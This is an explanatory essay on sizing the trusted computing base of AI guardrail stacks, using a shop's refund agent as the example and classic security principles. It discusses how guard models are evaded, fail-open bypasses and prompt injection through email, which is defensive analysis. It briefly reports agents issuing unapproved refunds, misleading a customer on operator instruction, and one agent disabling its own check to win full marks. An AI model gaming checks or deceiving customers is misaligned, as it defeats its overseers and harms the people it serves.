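# Sizing the Trusted Computing Base of an AI Guardrail Stack

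## What a trusted computing base is and what an AI guardrail stack contains

An AI guardrail is a check on what an AI model reads, writes or does. Companies put guardrails around chatbots and around agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending a message, editing a file or moving money. Some guardrails are themselves models that screen text for harmful content, while others are a few lines of ordinary code that, for example, refuse a payment above a limit. Both kinds work only if other software gives them the right input, enforces their decisions and leaves no way to bypass them, and if people configure all of it correctly.

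In computer security, the trusted computing base (TCB) is the full set of parts whose failure could break a stated security guarantee. Testing only the screening model covers one of those parts, and perhaps not the weakest.

Suppose an online shop has a support agent that reads customers' email and can issue refunds. A classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, screens what the agent reads and writes. A gate, made of ordinary deterministic code, allows or refuses each refund the agent proposes. The shop wants to promise that no customer ever gets back more than they paid. To find out what that promise depends on, it can use ideas that security engineers developed decades before language models existed.

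### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. It worried most that a user with a legitimate account would write a program to take over the machine. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed to meet that threat with a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use anything outside itself. The monitor uses a table in which each row is a subject (a user or a program), each column is an object (a file, a device, another program), and each cell lists the operations the subject may perform on the object. When a program tries to read a file, the monitor looks up the matching cell and allows or refuses the read.

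Anderson required any real mechanism built on this idea to be tamper proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyze and test completely. Complete analysis is necessary because the monitor is the system's security, and nobody has grounds for certifying the system unless someone can establish that the monitor works in all cases. Constant invocation matters a good deal for guardrails because if a system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper proof and open to complete analysis.

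Anderson then applied the requirements to a real machine, the HIS 635 mainframe with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But the program had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the operating system itself was counted as the checker, it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely. The system was not tamperproof either, since several teams had already broken in. Anderson did not consider break-in exercises good evidence of safety, because they can reveal flaws, but the system's security remains unknown when a team finds none.

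### From the monitor to the trusted computing base

Most commercial systems had nothing as compact as Anderson's checker, but the Department of Defense (1985) still needed a way to rate them. Its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, usually called the Orange Book, used the term trusted computing base (TCB) for whatever did the checking, whether a small kernel or the entire system. It formally defined the TCB as "the totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including hardware and firmware, that together enforce a security policy. Anything outside the TCB "need not be trusted to maintain protection".

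Two details of the standard carry over to AI. First, correct enforcement depends on both the mechanisms and correct input from administrators, such as a user's clearance level. Such data is trusted input, because the guarantee depends on it even though it is not code. Second, the Department of Defense observed that when security is added to a system after it is built, the TCB extends to much of the system. Evaluators then have to rely on test results, and no test of something so complex is exhaustive. The standard put such systems in its lower classes. Guardrails are very often added this way, to a model and an application that already exist.

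*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) defines the TCB as a small amount of software and hardware that security depends on, as distinct from a much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security. This is a sharper test than a list of protection mechanisms because it includes parts that nobody built for protection. For example, it includes code that reads a refund amount from a model's answer, because the shop loses money if that code misreads the amount.

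They corrected themselves a paragraph later. A failure outside the TCB can affect users by making the system deny access it should have granted, but it must never make the system grant access it should have denied. They called this property "fail-secure". If the shop's mail server goes down, honest customers wait for their refunds, but nobody receives one they should not have. Lampson and colleagues also showed how this property keeps a TCB small. Gathering the evidence for a decision may require searching many distant machines, but a short algorithm can check it. Only the checking and the encryption it relies on have to be inside the TCB.

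In security, a "trusted" component is one that can harm you if it fails or misbehaves, although the word is praise in ordinary speech. A neighbor who holds your spare key is trusted in this sense because they can enter your house, but you would need evidence to know whether they are trustworthy. Gollmann (2006), in *Why Trust is Bad for Security*, recalled that security engineers of the 1980s made the same distinction: trusted components "are those that can hurt you", while trustworthy ones came with evidence that they would not. Being part of the trusted computing base therefore doesn't make a component safe, and a longer list of trusted components means more of them can hurt you.

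### Economy, mediation and safe defaults

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for protection mechanisms. It presents them more as warnings than as absolute rules, so a design that violates one should be reviewed carefully. Three of the eight apply directly to guardrails.

Economy of mechanism means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. This is good advice for any software, but Saltzer and Schroeder gave a reason specific to security. An error that opens an unwanted access path does not show up in normal use, because users don't usually try improper paths. Someone has to find it by inspecting the code line by line, which only works if there is little code.

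Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when people are most tempted to switch checks off. It requires a reliable way to identify who is making each request. Stored results of earlier checks are suspect because they can become outdated. For example, if the shop's gate stores yesterday's finding that a customer is in good standing, and staff flag the account for fraud this morning, the stored finding is wrong until something updates it.

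The principle of fail-safe defaults is to refuse everything that is not explicitly permitted. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a mistake in a list of what is allowed tends to block something legitimate, which somebody soon complains about, while a mistake in a list of what is forbidden tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed for a long time.

A related rule covers what happens when a check errors, times out or returns something unreadable. The system can fail closed, which means refusing the request, or fail open, which means continuing without the check. Suppose the shop's classifier slows down under heavy load, and the code that calls it waits two seconds and then passes the email to the agent anyway. The shop has no working classifier during the slowdown, but nothing looks wrong because customers are still getting prompt replies. Failing closed has a more visible drawback,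 since an outage of the guard becomes an outage of customer support. The choice is often made in a few lines of error handling that nobody thinks of as part of the guard, but those lines are in the TCB if the guarantee relies on the classifier.

### One refund request, step by step

A guardrail stack consists of the checks around a model and the software that supplies their inputs and carries out their decisions. Suppose a customer writes that a kettle from order 4471 arrived cracked and asks for a $60 refund.

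The shop's software accepts the email, matches the sender to a customer record and extracts the text from its formatting. In Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, é can be one character or an e followed by a separate accent. The two look identical on a screen, and a normalizer converts such variants to a single standard form. Next, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary, because models compute on numbers.

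A guard model, here the classifier, reads the tokens and returns a score. If the score is acceptable, the message goes to the main model, along with the shop's standing instructions and the customer's order history. Many stacks also use a guard to check the main model's output. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes this arrangement for the company's Claude Opus 4 model, in which additional language models read inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons.

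The main model writes a reply to the customer and, in the same output, proposes an action, usually as a short piece of text that names a tool and its arguments. An action parser turns this text into a structured record with separate fields for the action (refund), the order (4471) and the amount (60 dollars). The gate checks the record against the shop's policy and order database, then allows or refuses it. If the gate allows it, a tool adapter converts the record into a real request to the payment company and signs in with the shop's credentials. This request is the first step that moves money, so any other program that can call the adapter can also move money, even if the gate would have refused the action.

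Last, a log records the message, the score, the proposed action, the verdict and the payment. The Department of Defense required systems to protect such records against alteration and destruction, so that investigators could trace an action to the person responsible. A log cannot stop a bad refund, so whether it belongs to the TCB depends on whether the shop promises to prevent wrong refunds or to be able to trace them. Anthropic similarly separates its real-time guards from what it calls offline monitoring, which reviews traffic afterwards. The offline monitors perform better because they can use more time and computing power, but they cannot intervene in real time.

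### How a guard model decides, and how a gate does

A typical classifier ends its computation with a single number, *z*, which can be any size, positive or negative. A standard formula squeezes it into a score between 0 and 1:

*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A *z* of −2 gives a score of about 0.12, and a *z* of 1.4 gives about 0.80. A score near 1 means the text resembles the forbidden examples in the model's training data. An engineer picks a threshold *t*, and ordinary code blocks the message if the score *s* is at least *t*.

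Suppose the shop receives 10,000 emails a day, and 20 of them try to manipulate the agent. With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier catches 18 of the 20 and wrongly blocks 1% of the honest emails, about 100. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 catches one more manipulative email but blocks 4% of the honest ones, about 400, so some 300 more customers get no answer. In practice, the scores do not separate the two groups perfectly, so no threshold eliminates both kinds of error.

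Emails can slip through even when every component works as its builders intended. Anthropic's report concedes that no classifier is perfect and that some messages will inevitably be wrongly blocked. It also records that outside testers found a small number of potentially effective ways past the guards. The training method helps explain these errors. Anthropic's staff described prohibited, borderline and clearly permissible uses, generated artificial examples of each, and trained models on them. The categories are therefore written down, but the exact line between them is encoded in the trained model's parameters, and nobody can read it from those.

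The gate's complete rule might be to allow a refund if the order belongs to the customer who wrote and the refund, plus any earlier ones on that order, is no more than the price paid, and to refuse everything else. A reviewer can read this rule in a minute, test it with refunds of $60.00 and $60.01 on a $60 order, and reason about every possible amount at once. The rule also follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, since it specifies what is allowed. A classifier that blocks text it recognizes as bad allows everything else, so its misses can go unnoticed, as Saltzer and Schroeder warned.

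By Anderson's requirements, a gate might qualify as a true reference monitor for refunds. A guard model does not, because it has millions or billions of learned numbers, and testing can estimate how often it errs but cannot examine every case. The gate's clarity comes at the expense of scope, since it checks only a record with a few fields. It cannot determine whether the kettle was really cracked, so it will approve a fraudulent claim for 60 dollars as readily as an honest one. Shops want classifiers because rules cannot easily express conditions like "this email is trying to deceive the agent".

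### What lies underneath and behind

All of these components depend on other software and on hardware. Serving software loads the models' weights (the learned numbers), groups incoming requests and passes them to the processors. Compilers translate the source code of the gate, the parser and the other programs into machine instructions. An operating system keeps one program out of another's memory, and all of it runs on hardware. A fault at any of these levels can turn a refusal into an approval even if the gate's own code is correct. In 1972, Anderson asked builders either to certify that compilers were free of hidden trap doors or to check their output independently. The reference monitor idea assumed correctly working hardware and reliable identification of users, but a TCB has to include both.

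The guardrail stack also depends on the tools and people that can change it. A build pipeline turns source code into the programs that run in production, so anyone who controls the pipeline also controls the gate. Operators edit the configuration files that hold the classifier's threshold, the refund policy and the list of which traffic goes through the guard. If an operator sets the threshold to 5 instead of 0.5, the comparison code will still work correctly, but the classifier will never block anything because no score can exceed 1.

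Anthropic lets organizations it has vetted apply for exemptions from certain classifier actions, and it keeps monitoring their use. Exemptions are reasonable because some legitimate science overlaps with what the classifiers block. But under Anderson's corollary about suspended checks, each exempted account, and each person who can add a name to the exemption list, becomes part of the TCB of any guarantee that depends on the classifier.

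## Stating the guarantee and deciding which components it depends on

Nobody can list the trusted computing base (TCB) of the shop's support agent until the shop states what it is promising, because the same software can have different TCBs under different promises. If the shop promises every customer an answer within a day, the mail server is in the TCB, because an outage breaks the promise. If it promises that no customer gets back more than they paid, the mail server is outside the TCB, because an outage can't cause an excess refund.

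### A sentence that could be false

A usable guarantee describes something that must never happen, precisely enough that a person reading the payment records could point to a violation. "The refund agent is safe" is not usable because no event would clearly contradict it. "No refund above the limit" is nearly good enough, but it is unclear whether the limit applies to each refund or to their total. If the limit is $500 per refund, an agent that pays $400 twice on the same order would not violate the guarantee. The shop should instead guarantee that the refunds on an order never total more than the customer paid for it.

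The guarantee must also name an adversary, since few guarantees hold against everyone. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes five kinds: outsiders who use the agent as any customer would, people who control content it reads, suppliers of tampered software or models, insiders who can edit prompts and settings, and attackers who have taken over an outside service the agent relies on. The shop's natural choice is anyone who can send it email, including someone posing as a customer. It may exclude its own payments administrator, who could send money without the agent, if it records the exclusion.

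*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a design for an operating system for agents, describes in detail which attacks it excludes. Its threat model includes an attacker who can craft any input, supply malicious tools and plant false entries in the agent's memory. It assumes the attacker cannot forge digital signatures, take over the host's operating system kernel, or reach models, tools and storage except through the system's own checkpoints. If one of these assumptions is false, the guarantee that relies on it no longer holds.

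### The boundary test

Once the shop has settled on the sentence and the adversary, it can ask of each component whether the guarantee could fail if that component behaved as badly as possible while everything else worked as designed. "As badly as possible" means as if the adversary had written the component, which is a much harsher test than asking what bugs it probably has. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting an agent's long-term memory, keeps its language models out of the TCB by this test, because its theorems hold even if a model acts adversarially. Its TCB contains ordinary software instead, including an interpreter, a parser and the channel that distinguishes what the user typed from what they pasted. *Kairos* (2026) likewise treats the agent and its model as fully adversarial.

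The harm a component can do depends on what it can reach. Zou and colleagues criticize Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit because its policy engine runs in the same process as the agent, so a compromised agent could alter the policy or skip the check. Similarly, a text-formatting library that can do little harm in its own process could rewrite the gate if it shared memory with it.

*AGATE* (2026), a defense that checks agents' tool calls as they happen, includes in its list of trusted components the code that intercepts the calls and the code that delivers human approvals. It also warns that leaving the rest of the agent's supporting software off the list does not remove the dependence on it.

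The shop should then ask whether each component's failure could cause a wrong approval or only a wrong refusal. Lampson and colleagues described a fail-secure property, under which an untrusted component may cause a wrong refusal but never a wrong approval. A normalizer that garbles an order number causes a legitimate refund to be refused, so it stays outside the TCB for the refund limit.

Error handling can change which components the guarantee depends on. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, added gates to a simulated airline agent. Each gate reads the booking database before a change goes through. The gates fail open so that a bug in one does not block legitimate requests, but this means anything that can crash a gate can cause a wrong approval. The TCB therefore includes the network connection, whereas if the gates failed closed, a slow connection could only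 cause refusals.

Wrong refusals don't threaten a security guarantee, but they still matter to the business. One gate that Reddy and colleagues audited, a check on baggage changes, blocked 42 changes, 40 of which appear in the benchmark's correct solutions.

### No refund above the limit

Suppose the adversary controls the main model completely and makes it propose a $10,000 refund on the $60 kettle a thousand times. The gate looks up the price and refuses each time. The main model, its instructions and the classifier that screens its input are therefore outside the TCB.

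The trusted computing base includes the gate and the order database that supplies the price and the earlier refunds. The database must record each refund before the gate checks the next one, or two simultaneous requests could both pass. The tool adapter, the payment credentials and any other program that holds those credentials are also part of the trusted computing base.

Whether the action parser belongs in the TCB depends on where the adapter gets the amount it pays. If the adapter uses exactly the record that the gate approved, a parser that misreads $6 as $60 can lose the shop money but can't cause a payment over the limit, so it can stay outside the TCB. If the adapter rereads the amount from the model's text, the gate may check one amount and the adapter pay another, so the parser belongs in the TCB.

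The refund limit is trusted input, so anyone who can edit it is in the TCB. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) describes a refund agent that proposed 847 actions while handling 200 simulated requests. The policy allowed 423, refused 312 and sent 112 to a person for approval. When the researchers replayed the same actions with the limit raised from $500 to $1,000 and the code unchanged, the policy allowed 89 of the actions it had previously refused. The person who approves the escalated cases is also in the TCB if their approval can override the limit. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents, includes the human approver in its TCB, along with any administrator who has direct access to the database.

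Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested a refund limit in a simulation of Skilder, their own company's product. Six models, run ten times each, faced a user who demanded an immediate $1,200 refund when support could pay at most $500 per refund. When the models had every tool available and the refund tool had no limit, a refund went through in 54 of the 60 trials. Splitting the work among specialist agents produced the right behavior in at least 54 of 60, but nothing would have stopped those agents from paying the full amount. When a gate enforced the limit, no refund exceeded $500.

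That last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because only one attempt above the limit reached the gate. A better reason to trust the limit is that a reviewer can read the rule. In nine other trials, the model paid out $500 that the customer had not agreed to accept as a substitute. Those refunds were wrong but within the guarantee. Stettler and colleagues point out that preventing them would take an additional rule, such as one requiring the customer's recorded acceptance or a manager's authorization.

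### No refund to someone else's account

The shop's next guarantee is that every refund goes to an account belonging to the customer who placed the order. A gate that enforces the limit may not enforce this guarantee. The refund tool in *trajectory-judge* (2026), a test of how well AI judges notice agents' mistakes, checks that the order exists, that it hasn't already been refunded and that the amount is within the order total. In one scenario, the order belongs to someone other than the person asking, and the tool would issue the refund anyway. Only the model's judgment can prevent that, so the model is in the TCB for this guarantee.

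A gate can remove the model from the trusted computing base again if it can decide from facts it looks up itself. In one of the airline tasks that Reddy and colleagues ran, the user lied to get a cancellation that the policy forbade. Agents with the gate handled the task correctly in 16 of 16 runs, against at most 1 of 16 without it, because the gate used the booking record instead of the user's account.

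In an example from *LedgerAgent* (2026), a customer asked for a refund to a payment method that was neither the one used for the order nor a gift card on their profile. The gate blocked the call and returned the reason to the model, which then got the customer to agree to a refund to the original gift card.

The exact rule determines how much the shop has to trust. If refunds can go only to the original payment method, an impostor who fools the entire system just sends the real customer their money back, so the software that matches senders to customer records can stay outside the TCB. If refunds can also go to any account on the customer's profile, the TCB includes the profile database and every way of adding an account to it, including the staff who add accounts over the phone.

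Under that looser rule, the gate also has to get the requester's identity from a source other than the model. In one task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), the agent could easily pick the wrong customer, because another customer's account closely resembles the requester's. If the model supplies both the customer's identity and the refund, a gate that compares the two is only checking one model output against another. The identity should come from the sender match, which then has to be reliable.

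### No harmful text to customers

A support agent can do harm without moving any money. In another task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, the operator has told the agent never to say that a refund was denied, but to say that the request is with Finance, although nobody has sent it there. An agent that follows this instruction misleads the customer without triggering the refund gate, because it never proposes a refund.

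Suppose the shop promises that no reply contains a threat, dangerous advice or a false statement about a refund. People will disagree about some replies, but a reviewer could point to clear violations. A gate cannot enforce this promise on free text. Reddy and colleagues restrict their method to rules that a program can decide from the proposed call and the current database, and say that policies requiring interpretation or human judgment need something else. A list of banned words would catch some threats but miss a politely worded false statement about a refund.

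Unless a person reads every reply, a guard model therefore has to judge what the replies mean. The shop could avoid needing one by having the agent choose from replies that staff wrote in advance, but then the agent would no longer write its own. If the agent writes replies and a guard model checks them, the TCB includes the guard model's weights, its threshold and the code that holds each reply until the check is complete.

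Adding the guard does not remove the main model from the trusted computing base unless the guard is faultless. A real guard misses some harmful replies, and a main model behaving as badly as possible would write exactly those.

The table applies the test to the whole stack, assuming that the gate fails closed and runs in a process of its own.

| Component | Refund limit | Right account | Harmful text |
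|---|---|---|---|
| Sender matching | Out | In, unless only the original payment method is allowed | Out |
| Main model | Out | Out, if the gate gets the customer's identity elsewhere | In |
| Guard model and threshold | Out | Out | In |
| Action parser | In, unless the adapter pays only the approved record | Same as for the limit | Out |
| Gate and refund policy | In | In | Out |
| Order and payment records | In | In | In, for replies about refunds |
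| Tool adapter and payment credentials | In | In | Out |
| Code that releases replies | Out | Out | In |
| Operating system, compilers, hardware and people who can change the parts marked "In" | In | In | In |

### Whether a guard model belongs in the TCB

Papers from 2026 disagree about whether to include language models in a TCB at all. Dehghantanha's TCB includes the main model's weights, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the software that confines the agent's tools, the stored credentials, and the pipeline that indexes a company's own documents. Yet Dehghantanha also calls the model an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs validation before anything executes it.

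The two statements are compatible if they concern different failures. Tampering with the weights can plant hidden behavior, so the weights have to be intact. Even an intact model can follow instructions in a hostile email, so its output still needs checking. Counting the model as trusted makes sense for guarantees about what an agent says or discloses, but it is unnecessary for the refund limit, which would hold even if someone swapped the model. The definition behind the list covers anything whose compromise "undermines system security", without naming a guarantee. It could therefore include almost every component, since almost every one matters to some guarantee.

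Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, take the opposite position. The TCB in their Trinity design contains a parser, a policy engine, the tool adapters, a log, and a component that labels data and controls where it may flow. None of these may depend on a language model. They argue that a model receives its operator's instructions and a stranger's email as one stream of tokens, and nothing in the stream proves who wrote which part, because the stranger can imitate any marker. Some content can therefore fool a model that learned to separate the two by their content, including a guard model reading the same stream.

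Bhattarai and Vu present this as a theorem, but in their proof sketch they mostly assert that an attacker can cross any learned boundary, and they don't estimate how hard that is. Keeping models away from payments is justified without the theorem, because a simple gate can enforce the rule and a reviewer can check the gate. Trinity can support the guarantees about the refund limit and the right account, but not the one about harmful text. Bhattarai and Vu say that a user with permission to send email can still send harmful content. They also set targets for the design, such as wrongly blocking fewer than 5% of legitimate actions, but report no test results.

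AgentKernel falls between the two. Zou and colleagues first describe a TCB without language models: a registry of agent identities, a local security kernel, the three adapters through which an agent reaches models, tools and storage, part of the Linux kernel, and cryptography. In their discussion of limitations, they add two classifiers built on language models, one that screens incoming content for attempts to manipulate the agent and one that judges whether a proposed action fits the user's goal when fixed rules cannot decide.

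They concede that the TCB is large and "has not been minimized", and that it is still unknown how well the classifiers resist attack in this role. The longer list is correct under the boundary test because the classifiers' verdicts affect what the agent reads and does. Including classifiers in the TCB is also the only way to automate a guarantee that depends on meaning, though the shop would need another guard for outgoing replies. AgentKernel's fixed rules could be enough for the refund limit.

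*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) keeps classifiers outside the TCB but accepts that some policy decisions, such as recognizing sensitive data, may depend on them. Deterministic code then enforces the classifier's output, so if a classifier marks a harmful reply as harmless, the code will send it. Placing the classifier outside the TCB therefore relabels the dependence that AGATE warned about without removing it.

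Specifying what a classifier can do resolves much of the dispute. Suppose the shop adds a fraud classifier to its refund process. If a refund needs approval from both the gate and the classifier, the classifier can only turn approvals into refusals, so it is outside the TCB of the refund limit no matter how unreliable it is. It would be part of that TCB if it could approve a refund that the gate would have refused.

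### Why an error rate fits badly

A TCB argument shows that the guarantee holds if every part of the TCB is correct. Reviewers can try to establish that a gate is correct, but a guard model is known to make mistakes even when it works exactly as built. When the TCB includes a guard model, the condition is therefore false, and the argument gives no assurance about any particular reply.

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, compare using a language model to enforce a policy with using the no-execute bit, a hardware protection that marks a region of memory as data the processor must never run as a program. They ask whether anyone could build a defense on a no-execute bit that worked only some of the time. A checker that refuses 99% of forbidden requests lets the other 1% through. Nobody can prove that a language model will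 always enforce a policy, and attackers can search systematically for harmless-looking inputs that get past it.

Repeated attempts make this worse. If a guard missed 10% of harmful messages and each attempt were independent, an attacker would have about a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real attackers can do better because they can reuse whatever worked. A miss rate measured on ordinary traffic is therefore a poor guide to what a determined adversary can do.

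Every TCB contains fallible parts, but a guard model's errors depend on the text it reads, so a customer may be able to trigger one with an email. Security engineers rely on memory chips even though they occasionally fail, and a customer cannot normally write an email that makes a chip fail at the right moment. Human approvers also make mistakes that a clever message can provoke, so a TCB that includes them deserves the same doubt as one that includes a guard model.

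The shop can instead promise a rate, for example that fewer than one in 10,000 replies to ordinary customers is harmful. It can test this by having people read a random sample of replies. But this promise assumes a much weaker adversary. If the shop combines several guards to reach a better rate, it also can't just multiply their miss rates, because their errors may be correlated. Two guards that each miss 10% would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but 5% if the second missed half of what got past the first.

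*Position* (2026) argues for probabilistic guarantees built from several layers of checks, but acknowledges that the layers' individual and joint failure rates cannot be derived analytically for language-model agents. When several layers use the same underlying model, one weakness may defeat them all.

The shop can rely less on the guard. Ordinary code could write every sentence about a refund's status from the payment records. If the reply format kept those sentences in a separate field, the gate could reject any reply in which the model filled in that field itself. The model could still put a false claim about a refund in the free text. The guard would have to catch such claims, and the shop could promise only a rate at which it does so.

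## Listing the trusted components and measuring them

After applying the boundary test to each component, the shop has to record the yes-or-no answers in an inventory that someone else can check, and work out how much it has agreed to trust.

### A model inventory

*Beyond Natural Language* (He and Liu, 2026) describes LARA, a language in which an AI agent or a human researcher declares a claim, the evidence for it and any known objections. A deterministic checker then reports whether the claim is justified, defeated, contested or insufficiently supported. LARA isn't a guardrail, but its checker, like the shop's gate, has to reach the right verdict on a submission from an untrusted author.

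Its verdicts depend on nine components:

1. The decoder reads the submitted program.
2. The normalizer decides whether two statements are the same.
3. The static checker decides which evidence to admit and whether it supports the claim under the policy's rules.
4. The policy validator rejects a badly formed policy.
5. The attack checker decides whether the rules allow a given objection.
6. The registry connects the system to specialized proof checkers, with an adapter for each.
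7. The compiler turns the program into a graph of arguments and objections.
8. The status engine works out each claim's status from the graph.
9. The diagnostics report where a rejected program went wrong.

He and Liu list the trusted inputs separately from the trusted components. The inputs include the versioned policy and the digests (short fingerprints computed from a file's contents) of approved theories. A submitted program can use these inputs but cannot define them. He and Liu also list what they don't trust, such as the program's author and any proof submitted with the program. The shop should keep all three lists. Without the untrusted list, a reader can't tell whether the shop deliberately left the mail server out of the trusted components or forgot it.

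*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects when agents cheat on benchmark tests, and it adds a category that the shop also needs. The settings that come with each task are checked inputs, meaning the system validates them and doesn't let them override its rules. In the shop, the amount of a proposed refund is a checked input because the gate compares it with the price paid. The price is a trusted input because the gate has nothing to compare it with. Confusing the two can let an agent cheat. In one task in the study, an agent's submission contained a setting that turned off part of the check on it, and the agent received full marks.

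He and Liu call everything outside their lists untrusted, but the lists omit the operating system and the compiler for Haskell, the programming language they wrote the checker in. A fault in either could make the checker accept a bad program. Zheng and colleagues do include the machine that runs the evaluation, and they state that they trust its operating system and container runtime, the software that keeps programs apart.

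Removing a part is a good way to test whether it does what the inventory claims. He and Liu ran 655 test inputs through weakened versions of their checker. Without the check for unanswered mandatory questions, it accepted 18 programs that the full checker rejects, all built to have that flaw. Without the scan for undeclared conflicts, it wrongly accepted five programs. The shop could switch off its gate's ownership check in a test environment and see whether a refund on a stranger's order goes through. If the refund still fails, either another part does the same job or the test never exercises the ownership check.

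### Lines of code

The most common measure of size is source lines of code, usually excluding blank lines and comments. It is a reasonable starting point because, as Saltzer and Schroeder argued, somebody has to read the code.

The usual benchmark for a small TCB is seL4, a microkernel (an operating system kernel reduced to the few functions that need full control of the hardware). It had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly when its developers first finished proving it correct in 2009, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. The 200,000-line proof covered 7,500 of the C lines. Proof effort tends to grow with the square of the specification's size, so halving what a component has to do can save about three-quarters of the work.

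Even this well-studied kernel varies in size. seL4's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists about 10,000 lines for the verified version that runs on 64-bit RISC-V processors. In January 2020, the seL4 documentation listed 9,400 lines for the RISC-V version and 16,000 to 18,000 for the version that runs on x64, the processor type in most PCs. The shop should therefore count the lines in the version it runs, with the options it has enabled.

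An accurate line count can still leave out trusted code. microkerneldude's *Microkernels vs hypervisors* (2008), a post on seL4 researcher Gernot Heiser's blog, compares Xen, a hypervisor (a program that runs several operating systems on one machine), with OKL4, a microkernel that Heiser's company sold. Xen itself was 5 to 10 times the size of OKL4, but it also relied on a privileged virtual machine containing a complete Linux system, which brought its TCB to around a million lines. OKL4 could run security-critical code with a TCB of 15,000 lines. Heiser had a commercial interest in the comparison, but it is right to count the privileged Linux system, because a fault in it could break the isolation between the other virtual machines.

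*3 key considerations for your trusted compute base* describes the same mistake in a software project whose team said it had reduced its TCB to one tiny component. The rest of the stack, including a full Linux distribution, was no more trustworthy than before. The team seemed to assume that attackers would target only the part it had labeled as trusted.

The amount of trusted code can also differ greatly between systems that do roughly the same job. *JVM TCB* (Appel and Wang, 2002) measured several Java virtual machines, which run programs that may come from strangers, and found between 36,000 and 229,000 lines of trusted code. All of them excluded one large component, the compiler that translates Java source code into an intermediate form called bytecode. The virtual machine doesn't have to trust this compiler because it checks the bytecode's safety before running it. The virtual machine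 usually does have to trust a second compiler, which turns the checked bytecode into machine instructions.

### How much smaller a trusted base can get

*Reducing TCB complexity for security-sensitive applications* (2006) describes three attempts to split existing programs into a small trusted part, called an AppCore, and a large untrusted remainder. The programs were an online shopping client, a virtual private network (VPN) gateway and an email signing tool. Before the split, a few hundred thousand lines of application code ran on millions of lines of systems software. Afterwards, the trusted part was tens of thousands of lines of application code on about a hundred thousand lines of systems software.

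The shopping client had the largest reduction. Singaravelu (2007), in *End-to-End Security of Information Flow in Web-Based Applications*, compares it with the Mozilla browser:

| Measure | Mozilla | AppCore |
|---|---|---|
| Whole program, lines | 978,000 | 10,000 |
| Encryption library, lines | 180,000 | 8,600 |
| HTML parser, lines | 19,000 | 200 |
| Whole program, McCabe complexity | 151,000 | 1,500 |

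The customer fills a shopping cart in the ordinary browser. At checkout, the AppCore takes over, shows the cart in a plain text box and collects the payment details. It encrypts the details and hands them to an untrusted Linux system, which sends them over the network. That system can lose the message, but it can't read it or change it without being detected. Systems researchers call the trusted code that makes this possible a trusted wrapper. In 2004, some of them argued for adding secure message passing to hypervisors so that secure systems could move more of their work to untrusted components in this way.

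The hundredfold reduction in the table needs some qualification. The AppCore does one job, and the web server has to send it the cart in a special format. A transaction took 43.5 milliseconds instead of 39.1, which no customer would notice. But the AppCore's 10,000 lines run on roughly 100,000 lines of systems software, so counting only the AppCore would leave out about nine-tenths of the trusted code. The VPN gateway and the email signer shrank by factors of 3 and 5, which may be more typical.

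McCabe complexity counts the independent paths through each function, which is roughly the number of decisions in it plus one. It gives a minimum number of tests for the function. The shop's gate, with one condition on ownership and one on the amount, would score about 3. In principle, it can distinguish a long but simple list of settings from a short but complicated set of conditions. In Singaravelu's figures, though, it adds almost no information beyond the line count, since both programs have about one path for every six or seven lines.

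### Defect density

People count lines partly because they expect longer programs to contain more mistakes. Defect density is the number of known defects per thousand lines, and multiplying it by a program's size gives an expected number of defects. At an assumed density of one defect per thousand lines, Mozilla would have 978 defects and the AppCore 10.

This estimate is a weak predictor of security. Singaravelu says that line counts correlate only roughly with defects and uses them as a baseline. The density counts only the defects people have found, so a library can have a low density just because few people have examined it. An average over large projects also gives the shop little information about a 200-line gate. At the assumed density, the gate's expected number of defects is 0.2, but the actual number could be zero, one or several.

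Most defects also have no effect on the guarantee, yet a defect count gives a misspelled error message the same weight as a missing ownership check. Kauer, whose work on an operating system called NOVA reduced the trusted part of the system from millions of lines to under a hundred thousand, points out that one exploitable defect can be enough to give an attacker control of the whole machine. Klein and colleagues (2014) similarly warn that any kernel bug could cause arbitrary damage.

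In practice, small size has not been enough to make a kernel secure. Heiser (2026) writes in *seL4* that a typical conventional kernel is a thousand times the size of a microkernel, yet researchers have found critical vulnerabilities in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, three commercial systems built on microkernels. Someone still has to review the code thoroughly, though a low line count makes that practical.

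### Dependencies and interfaces

Counting components instead of lines shows how many separate things could go wrong and how many suppliers the shop relies on, but the number depends heavily on how the author groups them. The sixth component in He and Liu's list contains four proof checkers with an adapter for each, so they could as easily have reported a dozen components as nine.

Libraries make the count harder. Suppose the gate's 200 lines import two libraries, and those import 30 others. All 32 run in the gate's process, so all belong to the TCB even if the gate uses only one function from each. The shop should count every library its package manager installs, including those imported by other libraries. Singaravelu describes how a flaw in Internet Explorer's code for handling compressed pages let an attacker steal banking passwords, although that code didn't need access to them.

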